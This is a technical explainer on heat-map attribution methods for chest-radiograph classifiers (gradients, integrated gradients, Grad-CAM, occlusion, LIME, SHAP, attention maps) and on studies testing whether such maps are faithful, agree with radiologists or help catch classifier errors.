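"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range, which would be roughly 25 to 50 gray levels on an 8-bit radiograph. It reports little further change from averaging the maps from more than about 50 noisy copies of the image. Both settings were chosen by eye because there was no accepted way to measure how good a map is.

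Choosing by eye is risky because averaging may make the map more plausible but less faithful. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the specks may be accurate, since the network could really depend on pixels scattered across the image. *AdaptGrad* (2024) analyzes how the added noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid brightness. The network's response to these impossible images leaves further noise in the map, in a proportion of up to about 12.6%. A radiograph's black background would be especially exposed to this, because half of all random changes to a fully black pixel push its brightness below the valid minimum.

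### Integrated gradients and the baseline image

Gradients also fail when a score has saturated. Suppose the score rises with the brightness x of some region until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). If x is 2, the region accounts for the entire score of 1, but the gradient is 0 because making the region slightly brighter or darker doesn't change the score. A classifier could respond this way to a large, obvious effusion, and the gradient map would then leave the effusion dark.

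Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up gradients over the whole way from a baseline image to the real one. The baseline stands for the absence of anything to see, and for photographs they use a black image. The procedure, called integrated gradients, fades the real image in from the baseline in small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its real and its baseline brightness:

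IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's score, x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (real image). In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1.

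The pixels' numbers always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If a radiograph scores 0.62 for effusion and the black image scores 0.02, the numbers for all 102,400 pixels add up to 0.60. Software can only approximate the integral, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total. They advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off.

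Completeness guarantees the total attribution, but how that total is divided among the pixels depends on the baseline. In the saturated example, a baseline of 3 instead of 0 gives the region an attribution of 0, because the score is 1 at both the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. They note that an image of random noise would also qualify, but that a black image may give cleaner-looking edges.

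On a radiograph, black shows air. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall and makes a dark area, so darkness is part of the evidence. Suppose the raw score falls by 0.004 for every gray level a fully black pixel gains. With a black baseline, the pixel's attribution is (0 − 0) × (−0.004) = 0, and any other fully black pixel would also get zero. With a white baseline, it is (0 − 255) × (−0.004) = 1.02. The same network and radiograph can therefore produce a map that leaves the pixel blank or one that marks it as strong evidence, depending on the baseline.

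Sundararajan and colleagues also tried the method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The map highlighted a few spots that looked like lesions, with positive numbers around their edges and negative numbers inside. The researchers took this to mean that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on radiographs, with discouraging results.

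The argument for integrated gradients is mostly mathematical. When a map looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the method or the network is at fault, so Sundararajan and colleagues set out requirements that any good method should meet. If the image and the baseline differ in only one pixel and get different scores, that pixel must get a nonzero attribution. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input must also get the same attributions, however differently they are built. The second requirement is reasonable, but it means that the map describes only how outputs depend on inputs, not the steps in between. They acknowledge that the method does not address the network's logic or how features interact.

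They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that meets a longer list of requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and they supply four other sets of requirements that do single out the method. Such proofs are only as persuasive as the requirements, and they don't help anyone choose a baseline.

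### Class activation maps, worked by hand

The methods so far go all the way back to the pixels. Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced, stops at the network's last feature maps. A feature map is the grid of values that one feature takes across the image. DenseNet-121 averages each grid before it takes a weighted sum, and CAM does the same arithmetic in the opposite order. It takes the weighted sum at each position first, and the resulting grid is the heat map:

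M(position) = w₁f₁(position) + w₂f₂(position) + …

For example, a toy network has two features, four positions and no constant term. Its weights are 0.5 for the first feature and 1 for the second.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Heat map | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

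The network's score is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.5. The heat map has 0.5 × 4 = 2 at the top left and 1 × 2 = 2 at each of the bottom positions, and its mean is 6/4 = 1.5. The two numbers have to match, since changing the order of additions doesn't change a total. (In a network with a constant term b, the mean of the map is z − b. Zhou and colleagues add up the positions where DenseNet-121 averages them, so in their version the sum of the map equals the score.)

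For networks like this, the heat map is the score spread out over the image. Suppose a classifier flags an effusion, and the map shows a strong red patch at the base of the lung. A high score always produces positive areas somewhere on the map, whether or not the patient has an effusion, so a doctor who becomes more confident because the patch is strong has counted the same evidence twice. The patch adds only a location, and Chapagai and colleagues accordingly describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of evidence that the score already summarizes.

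CAM works only if a network averages its last feature maps and then goes straight to the scores. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended it to other convolutional networks by using gradients in place of the final weights. For each feature map k, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over all N positions of the map:

αₖ = (1/N) Σ ∂z/∂fₖ(position)

It then uses these averages as weights and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

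L(position) = ReLU(α₁f₁(position) + α₂f₂(position) + …)

In the toy network, raising feature 1 by one unit at a single position raises its mean by ¼ and the score by α₁ = 0.5/4 = 0.125. Likewise, α₂ is 0.25. The Grad-CAM map is 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which is the CAM map divided by four, so it produces the same picture. Chapagai and colleagues computed both kinds of map for eight NIH radiographs. After they rescaled for the number of positions, the two differed by less than 0.00002, and the highest value on a map was 31.25.

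The ReLU can hide evidence against a finding. If the toy network gains a third feature, perhaps a pattern typical of healthy lung, with the values 0, 4, 0 and 0 and a weight of −0.5, the score drops from 1.5 to 1 and the CAM map becomes 2, −2, 2 and 2. After the ReLU, the map is 2, 0, 2 and 2 again, so the picture is unchanged although the score has fallen by a third. Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because negative areas in photographs often belong to other objects. When they left it out, the rate at which maps failed to locate the right object rose from 60% to 75%. The ReLU is therefore useful for locating objects, but a radiologist may want to see which areas counted against a finding. Grad-CAM can show these areas if the software reverses the sign of the gradients before applying the ReLU.

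### Layer and resolution

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer. Earlier layers have finer grids (20 by 20 one stage before the end of DenseNet-121), but Selvaraju and colleagues found that, on photographs, maps located objects less accurately the earlier the layer, because the features there respond to small local patterns. The last convolutional layer often gave the best-looking maps, and they use it as the standard choice. However, a map's appearance is evidence only of its plausibility. If a classifier relied on a fine texture, a map from an earlier layer might show this better, even if it looked worse.

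The last layer's grid is coarse. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness*, Djoumessi and Berens (2026) made maps for a network trained to detect early diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. The maps had 16 by 16 cells, each with a single value covering 32 by 32 pixels, in a task that depends on spotting subtle lesions. Heat maps rarely look this coarse because software enlarges them to the size of the image and blends neighboring cells, which produces the smooth red glow with a bright center.

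Making the grid finer can make the network less accurate at naming objects. Zhou and colleagues changed the final grid of the network GoogLeNet from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. With five guesses allowed per photograph, the network failed to locate the object in 43% of photographs, down from 49%, but failed to name it in 13%, up from 11%. Selvaraju and colleagues instead multiply the coarse map by a fine-grained gradient map. The result looks much sharper, with stripes visible on a tiger cat, but the fine detail comes from a different method.

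### Hiding parts of the image

Occlusion needs no calculus and no access to the network's weights. Cover part of the image, run the classifier again and record how much the score drops:

drop = f(whole image) − f(image with the region covered)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) tests an image classifier by moving a gray square across photographs and recording the classifier's output at each position. Changing one answer on a COMPAS form, as in the parole case, is the same kind of test. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball". In another photograph, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to writing on a car, but covering a wheel affected the classification more, which shows that a feature can be very active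 without mattering much to the output.

The size of the square affects how sharp or smooth the map is. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths from 10 to 90 pixels and preferred 35 as a compromise. The number of runs depends on how far the square moves each time. Covering a 320 by 320 pixel radiograph with 32-pixel squares side by side takes 100 runs, while moving the square one pixel at a time takes 83,521.

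Occlusion has two weaknesses that a finer map would not fix. If a patient has fluid on both sides and either side would be enough for a high score, covering one side at a time barely changes the score, so both sides look unimportant on the map. The covered image is also unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may fall for that reason alone. No fill color is neutral on a radiograph, where a black square resembles air and a white one resembles bone or fluid.

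LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides many regions at once. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighboring pixels. It then makes many copies of the image with random sets of superpixels grayed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. Finally it fits a simple weighted sum, g, that predicts the classifier's score from which superpixels are visible, by choosing weights that minimize

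Σ π(copy) × [f(copy) − g(copy)]²

The factor π gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. Each superpixel's weight in g is its attribution, and the user sees the few superpixels with the largest weights. In 2016, LIME took around ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies for each explanation and, because of the computation required, ran LIME on only some of their radiographs.

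The simple sum can fit the classifier badly, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that the software can measure how well g matches the classifier on the altered copies and report the result, a warning that an ordinary heat map lacks. They also note that if a model labels a photograph "retro" because the whole picture has a sepia tint, no set of superpixels can explain the label, however well g is fitted. A classifier that relied on the overall exposure of a radiograph would cause the same problem.

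SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose a classifier gives these scores when it sees only certain regions of an image:

| Regions visible | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.3 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.8 |

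Region A adds 0.2 if it appears first and 0.6 if it appears after B, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Region B adds 0.1 if it appears first and 0.5 if it appears after A, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.7, exactly the difference between showing both regions and showing neither. Occlusion would assign 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B, a total of 1.1, because it counts the extra effect of having both regions together twice, once for each region.

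With M regions, the formula for region i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other regions and |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only this one meets three conditions. The contributions add up to the score, missing regions get nothing, and if the model changes so that a region adds more in every combination, its value does not fall.

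The proof assumes a definition of "missing" that someone has to choose. SHAP usually fills missing parts with values from a background collection of other images and averages the results, so each attribution is relative to that collection. An exact calculation is impossible for most images, since even 50 regions have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Lundberg and Lee therefore run the classifier on a sample of combinations and fit a weighted sum as LIME does, with a choice of π that yields Shapley values. Chapagai and colleagues instead used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, with 50 NIH radiographs as the background and 100 samples per explanation. A map labelled "SHAP" may therefore be closer to integrated gradients than to the formula above.

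Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same score differently. One example is a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the entire score of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value is ½ for each input, because the score stays at zero until both are present. Both methods satisfy many mathematical requirements, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

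### Vision transformers and attention maps

Gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP work on vision transformers because they need only an image and a score that responds to it. CAM does not work on the vision transformer that Chapagai and colleagues trained, because that model computes its scores from one extra list of numbers instead of averaging the lists for the 400 patches. They adapted Grad-CAM by treating each of the 768 numbers in a patch's list as a feature. They used the lists that enter the last attention layer, because the patches cannot affect the extra list after that layer. The result is a 20 by 20 map, but its mean no longer equals the score. AttnLRP, one of the methods designed for transformers, passes the score backward layer by layer and divides it among each layer's inputs.

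A transformer also computes attention weights, which are the proportions it uses to mix the patches' lists. These weights are easy to get, and people often plot the ones between the extra list and the patches as if they were a heat map. The name "attention" is misleading because it suggests that the weights show what the model attended to.

An attention weight gives the proportion of a patch's value that is added to the score, but not the value itself. A patch with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 adds 0.5, more than five times as much. A patch with a negative value can lower the score. The weights in the last layer also leave out earlier mixing, because by then each patch's list holds numbers from many other patches, and every layer also processes the lists in ways that attention weights don't record. Sundararajan and colleagues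 made a similar objection about an older kind of language network, where looking only at attention leaves out the network's memory. Some researchers multiply the attention weights of all the layers together, which accounts for the mixing but still leaves out the values.

A chest classifier computes all 14 scores from the same extra list, so the attention map for a radiograph is the same for pneumonia as for an enlarged heart. The map therefore can't show why the model flagged one and not the other.

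### The color scale

The last step is turning the numbers into colors, which can change the picture as much as the choice of method. Software commonly divides a map by its highest value, so the strongest spot is always bright red. If every value in the toy network's heat map were ten times smaller, the score would be 0.15 instead of 1.5, but the picture would be identical. A bright patch may therefore belong to a finding to which the classifier assigns a very low probability.

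Gradient maps have the opposite problem, because a few pixels often have far larger values than the rest. If one pixel has a value of 100 and no other exceeds 1, only that pixel is visible. Smilkov and colleagues warn that a map can come out almost entirely black without a cap, and they recommend capping values at the 99th percentile. On a 320 by 320 radiograph, this gives about 1,000 pixels the full color.

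Computing a heat map also requires deciding how to treat negative values. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer heat maps for everyday photographs by ignoring the sign, since a ball may be darker or lighter than its background. They found the sign informative for handwritten digits that are always white. Fluid on a chest radiograph is also consistently white, so ignoring the sign there might discard useful information.

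Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which makes the map sharper. But if the image contains an edge between black and white, the resulting map can show an edge even where the gradient map has none. A doctor might take the outline of a rib on such a map as a sign that the network had recognized the rib, when the outline came from the radiograph.

### Requirements, costs and outputs

The costs below are for one image and one finding.

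| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What it outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | The network's weights | One forward and one backward pass | Sensitivity of the score to a tiny change in each pixel |
| SmoothGrad | The weights and a noise level | About 50 forward and backward passes | Average sensitivity over noisy copies of the image |
| Integrated gradients | The weights and a baseline image | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | A share for each pixel; the shares add up to the score minus the baseline's score |
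| CAM | A network that averages its last feature maps | One forward pass, which also covers all other findings | A coarse grid whose mean is the raw score minus the constant |
| Grad-CAM | The weights and a choice of layer | One forward and part of a backward pass | A coarse grid of positive evidence |
| Occlusion | Only the ability to run the model; a patch size and filling | One run per patch position, from about a hundred to tens of thousands | The drop in score when a patch covers each area |
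| LIME | Only the ability to run the model; superpixels and a filling | About 1,000 runs | A weight for each superpixel, with an optional measure of fit |
| SHAP | The ability to run the model (some versions also need the weights); background images | 2ᴹ combinations for M regions if exact; usually a sample | A share for each region or pixel; the shares add up to the score minus the average background score |
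| Attention map | A transformer's attention weights | One forward pass | Mixing proportions for each patch, the same for every finding; not an attribution |

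## Whether heat maps reflect the model and mark the disease

A radiologist who sees a red patch at the base of a lung on a heat map might conclude that the classifier used that area, that the area is diseased, or that the classifier's answer is correct. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. A heat map is faithful if it matches what the classifier computes and plausible if it looks sensible to an expert. It can have either property without the other. Suppose a classifier detects pneumothorax by spotting the tube that doctors insert to drain the air. A faithful map would highlight the tube, and a radiologist looking for the air would think the map was wrong. A program that traced the lungs would produce a plausible picture containing no information about the classifier. Even faithful and plausible maps won't help anyone catch mistakes if they look the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

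Faithfulness is the hardest of these to test, because nobody knows what the correct map for a deep network looks like. So researchers mostly look for behavior that a faithful map would not show.

### Scrambling the network

The best-known check comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the network's weights with random numbers, and computed the map again. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a lot. They randomized a photograph classifier one block of layers at a time, starting from the output, and compared the maps at each step.

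Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail, like the tiger cat's stripes, from guided backpropagation. Detail that appears even without the learned weights can't be evidence of what the network learned.

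Integrated gradients fell in between. After several blocks had been randomized, the map still showed the bird's outline, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and that difference preserves parts of the photograph. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost as soon as the randomization began, so pixels that had counted for "bird" were now as likely to count against it. Someone looking at a map without signs would probably not notice the change.

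Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the training images. On new images, the networks did no better than chance. Yet their integrated gradients maps for handwritten digits still showed the digits clearly enough that an analyst could have taken the maps for legitimate explanations. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier.

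Failing the test is strong evidence against a heat-map method, but a useless method can pass. For example, a method that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator, then colored the pixels with the output, would pass. Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on their two chest classifiers, and the Grad-CAM maps of both passed. When they randomized only the final layer, the average correlation between old and new maps was 0.030 for the convolutional network and −0.125 for the vision transformer. The convolutional network's pass was almost inevitable, because its Grad-CAM map is a sum of feature maps weighted by that layer's weights, and random weights give a different sum.

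Whether a method passes also depends on the images and the scoring. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, scrambled networks trained on chest radiographs. They passed a method if its maps before and after scrambling were less alike than its maps of two different radiographs. Grad-CAM passed, as it had in the other two studies. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM also passed, although both had failed on photographs. The plain gradient, which had passed on photographs, passed for pneumonia and failed for pneumothorax. The results may have been lenient because chest radiographs all look rather similar. If the maps of two patients already resemble each other, a method can pass with less change after scrambling.

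### One attribution, many possible models

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on any attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's score minus the baseline's score. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate functions of each pixel, each pixel gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

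The problem already appears with a single input. Suppose a raw score depends only on the brightness of a watermark in the corner of a radiograph. The watermark has a gray level of 200, and the baseline is black. Completeness then fixes the attribution as the score at 200 minus the score at 0. Here are three invented networks whose scores follow straight lines between the values shown:

| | Score at 0 | Score at 100 | Score at 200 | Attribution | Effect of slightly dimming the watermark |
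| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| Network B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Score falls |
| Network C | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Score rises |

A and B get the same attribution, but only B responds to a small change. C responds most strongly, yet its attribution is zero. A user would be wrong to conclude from the zero that C ignores the watermark.

The theorem is that this can always happen. For any behavior near the image and any attribution, some model has both, provided that the class of models is flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, a condition neural networks easily meet. A rule might use the attribution to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature. Across all the models that could have produced the attribution, the rule's worst-case true positive rate can't exceed its worst-case false positive rate, which is also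 true of a coin flip. The plain gradient does better on one narrow question, the effect of a sufficiently small change, which it identifies correctly.

The theorem concerns changes that stop short of the baseline. In the table, the attribution gives the exact effect of turning the watermark completely black, which is what some users want to know. But this works only when the effects of different inputs add up. They did not in the SHAP example with two regions, where hiding region A lowered the score by 0.6 but its Shapley value was 0.4.

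The theorem also concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions predicted how the networks' outputs changed when a feature changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some tabular datasets, but all five methods were comparable to guessing on images.

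The image result is less alarming than it sounds, because the experiment treated each pixel as a separate feature, and radiologists don't need to know what happens when one pixel gets brighter. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, as neighboring pixels are, but that attributions to groups of features can succeed. The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which uses a coarse grid and doesn't guarantee completeness.

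Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. To learn whether a classifier responds to a watermark, one can change the watermark and check whether the score changes. This takes more work than looking at a heat map, but it measures the behavior directly.

### The pull of conspicuous objects

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) also tested a watermark, in *Feature salience*. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first, a translucent logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless. The third had no logos.

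The networks trained with the useful logo clearly relied on it. Their AUROC was 0.92 on photographs with the same pattern of logos as in training, and 0.79 when the logo was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the useless logo scored about 0.89 however the logos were distributed. If heat maps show what a network has learned, the logo should stand out much more for the networks that relied on it.

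Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP, and found that attribution to the logo's area hardly depended on whether the network had trained with a useful or a useless logo. In all three groups of networks, pixels in that area received about twice the average attribution when the logo was present and about the average when it was absent. The logo's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in attribution to that area, while its usefulness in training explained 2% or 3%.

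Then they reversed the number code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures stayed the same, and newly trained networks classified them equally well, but three of the five methods tended to give the logo less attribution than the same area received without it. For integrated gradients, this is probably partly because the baseline, an image of all zeros, had changed from black to white, and a bright logo is close to white. The way a programmer stores brightness shouldn't determine whether a logo looks important.

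Clark and colleagues conclude that a feature's conspicuousness affects attribution far more than anything the network has learned, which is slightly stronger than their evidence supports. An attribution method measures effects on the output, and a feature can affect the output without being a useful clue. The networks that had never seen a logo did a little worse on photographs with logos, so the logo did affect their output, and a faithful map might well highlight it. A network trained with the useless logo may also use the logo's pixels to infer what is underneath.

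Even on this charitable reading, the maps did not distinguish networks that were misled by the logo from those that were not. The experiment used small photographs of pets and one type of convolutional network, and it did not include Grad-CAM. For medicine, it is mostly a reason for caution when a heat map appears to succeed. Brain lesions often stand out on a scan, so a map may highlight one because of its contrast, even if the network ignored it.

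### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Agreement with experts is easier to measure, because radiologists can mark the disease. Arun and colleagues tested eight heat-map methods on two collections of chest radiographs, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They treated each pixel's brightness on the map as a prediction of whether it was diseased. They scored these predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every diseased pixel is brighter than every healthy one and close to 0 if the bright pixels are rarely diseased.

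For comparison, they averaged all the radiologists' markings in the training and validation data into one map, which is the same for every patient and uses neither the radiograph nor the classifier. This average map scored 0.142 on pneumothorax, where the eight methods ranged from 0.024 to 0.224, and 0.465 on pneumonia, where the methods ranged from 0.160 to 0.519. Only XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions of the image, beat the average map on either collection. Networks trained on the markings scored higher than every method, with 0.404 on pneumothorax and 0.596 on pneumonia.

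Arun and colleagues also checked whether a method gave similar maps for two separately trained networks of the same design (repeatability) and for two networks of different designs (reproducibility). The table shows the collections on which each method passed. In the last two columns, passing means a similarity above 0.5, where identical maps score 1.

| Method | Beats the fixed map | Changes when weights are scrambled | Repeatable | Reproducible |
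| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
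| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |

XRAI agreed best with the radiologists and gave the most consistent maps, but it failed the scrambling test on both collections because its maps did not change enough when the classifier was scrambled. A hospital choosing a method by how well its maps match radiologists' markings would have picked XRAI despite this failure. On pneumonia, SmoothGrad's maps of a scrambled network matched the radiologists' boxes better than its maps of the trained one.

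The repeatability results are harder to interpret. Two equally accurate networks can work differently, as Rudin argues in discussing the Rashomon set, and faithful maps of them should then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that maps of different models need not agree. But if a hospital installs a retrained version of the same classifier, a doctor may find the red patches in new places and not know whether the new version analyzes radiographs differently.

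Radiologists don't agree perfectly with each other either, so a fair test compares the maps with a human score. For a set of Stanford radiographs, two radiologists outlined each finding, and three others independently marked the single point that they thought represented it best. Chapagai and colleagues used 520 of these findings and counted a hit whenever the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline. The radiologists' hit rate was 0.888, compared with 0.575 for the convolutional network's maps and 0.381 for the vision transformer's.

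An earlier study by the Stanford benchmark's creators used it to compare seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion. All seven did worse than the radiologists overall. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but its hit rate averaged over ten findings was still 29% below theirs. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 66%, and maps generally did worse on small findings and on long or irregular ones. Maps could be poor even when the classifier was accurate. It recognized medical devices such as pacemakers and tubes with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the map's brightest point landed on the device only about 36% of the time. When the study compared whole areas instead of single points, Grad-CAM did match the reference outlines better than the other radiologists did for collapsed lung and for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

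Heat maps do best on large findings. On the NIH radiographs, the convolutional network's map hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time. It hit pleural thickening, a thin band along the edge of the lung, in only 5.3% of the cases in Hanoi. The result for hearts is weak evidence that the map is informative, because the heart is big and always in roughly the same place. A fixed dot in the right spot would probably have scored well too.

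Heat maps may work better on chest radiographs than on three-dimensional scans, because radiographs are flat. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, which proposes a different kind of network, a radiologist rated 150 heat maps from a conventional network for three-dimensional scans. The radiologist judged that 37 of the maps highlighted the slice containing the lesion and that none pointed to the lesion's core.

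When a map misses the disease, it may misrepresent the classifier, or it may correctly show that the classifier relied on another part of the image. These scores can't separate the two cases, so they can't settle whether the maps are faithful. Some of the misses clearly come from the classifier. Among findings at Stanford that the convolutional network had flagged, its maps had a hit rate of 0.687, compared with 0.541 for all the outlined findings, including those it had missed. The transformer's maps showed the opposite pattern, with a hit rate of 0.151 for flagged findings and 0.368 for all outlined findings. The scores do show that a doctor who uses a map to find the disease will often look in the wrong place, and that a network trained to outline disease would be a better tool.

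### Looking for errors in the map

Many people hope to use maps for a different purpose, which is to catch the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier flags an effusion but the map highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor can discard the flag. A map can be useful for this without outlining the disease precisely, as long as maps for wrong answers look odder than maps for right ones.

Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per model, each a yes or no about one finding on one radiograph. The radiographs came from the NIH, whose images the models had trained on, and from Stanford and Hanoi. For each map they computed enrichment, which is the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1, and a map concentrated on the chest has a higher value.

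The convolutional network's maps usually concentrated on the chest for both correct and wrong flags, with a median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 at the three sites. Fewer than 3% of its flags had maps with an enrichment below 1, so maps that highlight the shoulder are rare. A false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles the disease, so its map looks as sensible as the map for a correct flag.

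The natural alternative is the classifier's own confidence, the distance between its score and the decision threshold. The table gives each measure's AUROC for distinguishing the convolutional network's correct flags from its wrong ones.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |

The classifier's confidence predicted its errors only modestly well, but better than the heat map did at every site. To test whether combining the two would work better, Chapagai and colleagues built an error detector from the classifier's confidence and the agreement between its scores for a radiograph and for its mirror image. They fitted the detector on NIH patients, with and without the map's enrichment as an input, and tested it at all three sites. For both models, adding enrichment changed the detector's performance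 by less than 0.01 at the NIH and Stanford. In Hanoi, it made practically no difference for the transformer and lowered performance for the convolutional network by 0.023. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, any improvement was at most 0.011 at each site.

The detector got worse in Hanoi because the relation between map and correctness had reversed. After controlling for confidence, NIH flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi such flags were more likely to be right. A hospital that had used NIH data to calibrate a check on whether maps look sensible would have applied it backwards in Hanoi.

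Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal comes from the mix of findings. Enlarged hearts, which have the most concentrated maps, made up about 3% of the convolutional network's flags at the NIH and 15% in Hanoi. If flags for enlarged hearts are right more often than other flags in Hanoi, enrichment will seem to predict correctness there, even if it can't separate a truly enlarged heart from a false alarm. When the researchers looked at each finding separately, enrichment typically predicted correctness little better than guessing at both places (median 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi). The labels may also have contributed, since some NIH "errors" are probably real findings that the text-mined labels missed.

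For a doctor deciding which flags to believe, the network's confidence is a much better guide than how concentrated its heat map is. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. That share fell to 42.1% among the more confident half of the flags, but only to 50.3% among the half with the most concentrated maps. At the NIH, choosing flags by map concentration was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

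The main weakness of this test is that enrichment measures only whether a map lies on the chest, so a map for an effusion that highlights the top of the wrong lung counts as plausible. A radiologist would notice that error and could also check the highlighted spot for fluid. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists use the maps. Their results rule out a simple automatic check and make it unwise to trust a map just because it highlights the chest, but a trained reader might still learn more from the same map.

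Enrichment did carry some information about findings the classifier missed. Maps for missed findings tended to be more concentrated than maps for true negatives, because evidence just short of the threshold still appears on the map. The classifier's confidence already captures most of this. When the researchers refitted the detector with labels from each new hospital, adding enrichment improved its detection of missed findings by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi for the convolutional network, and by 0.052 at Stanford for the transformer. Even for that benefit, a hospital needs its own labelled cases, and Chapagai and colleagues think it would do better to use them to reset the decision thresholds.

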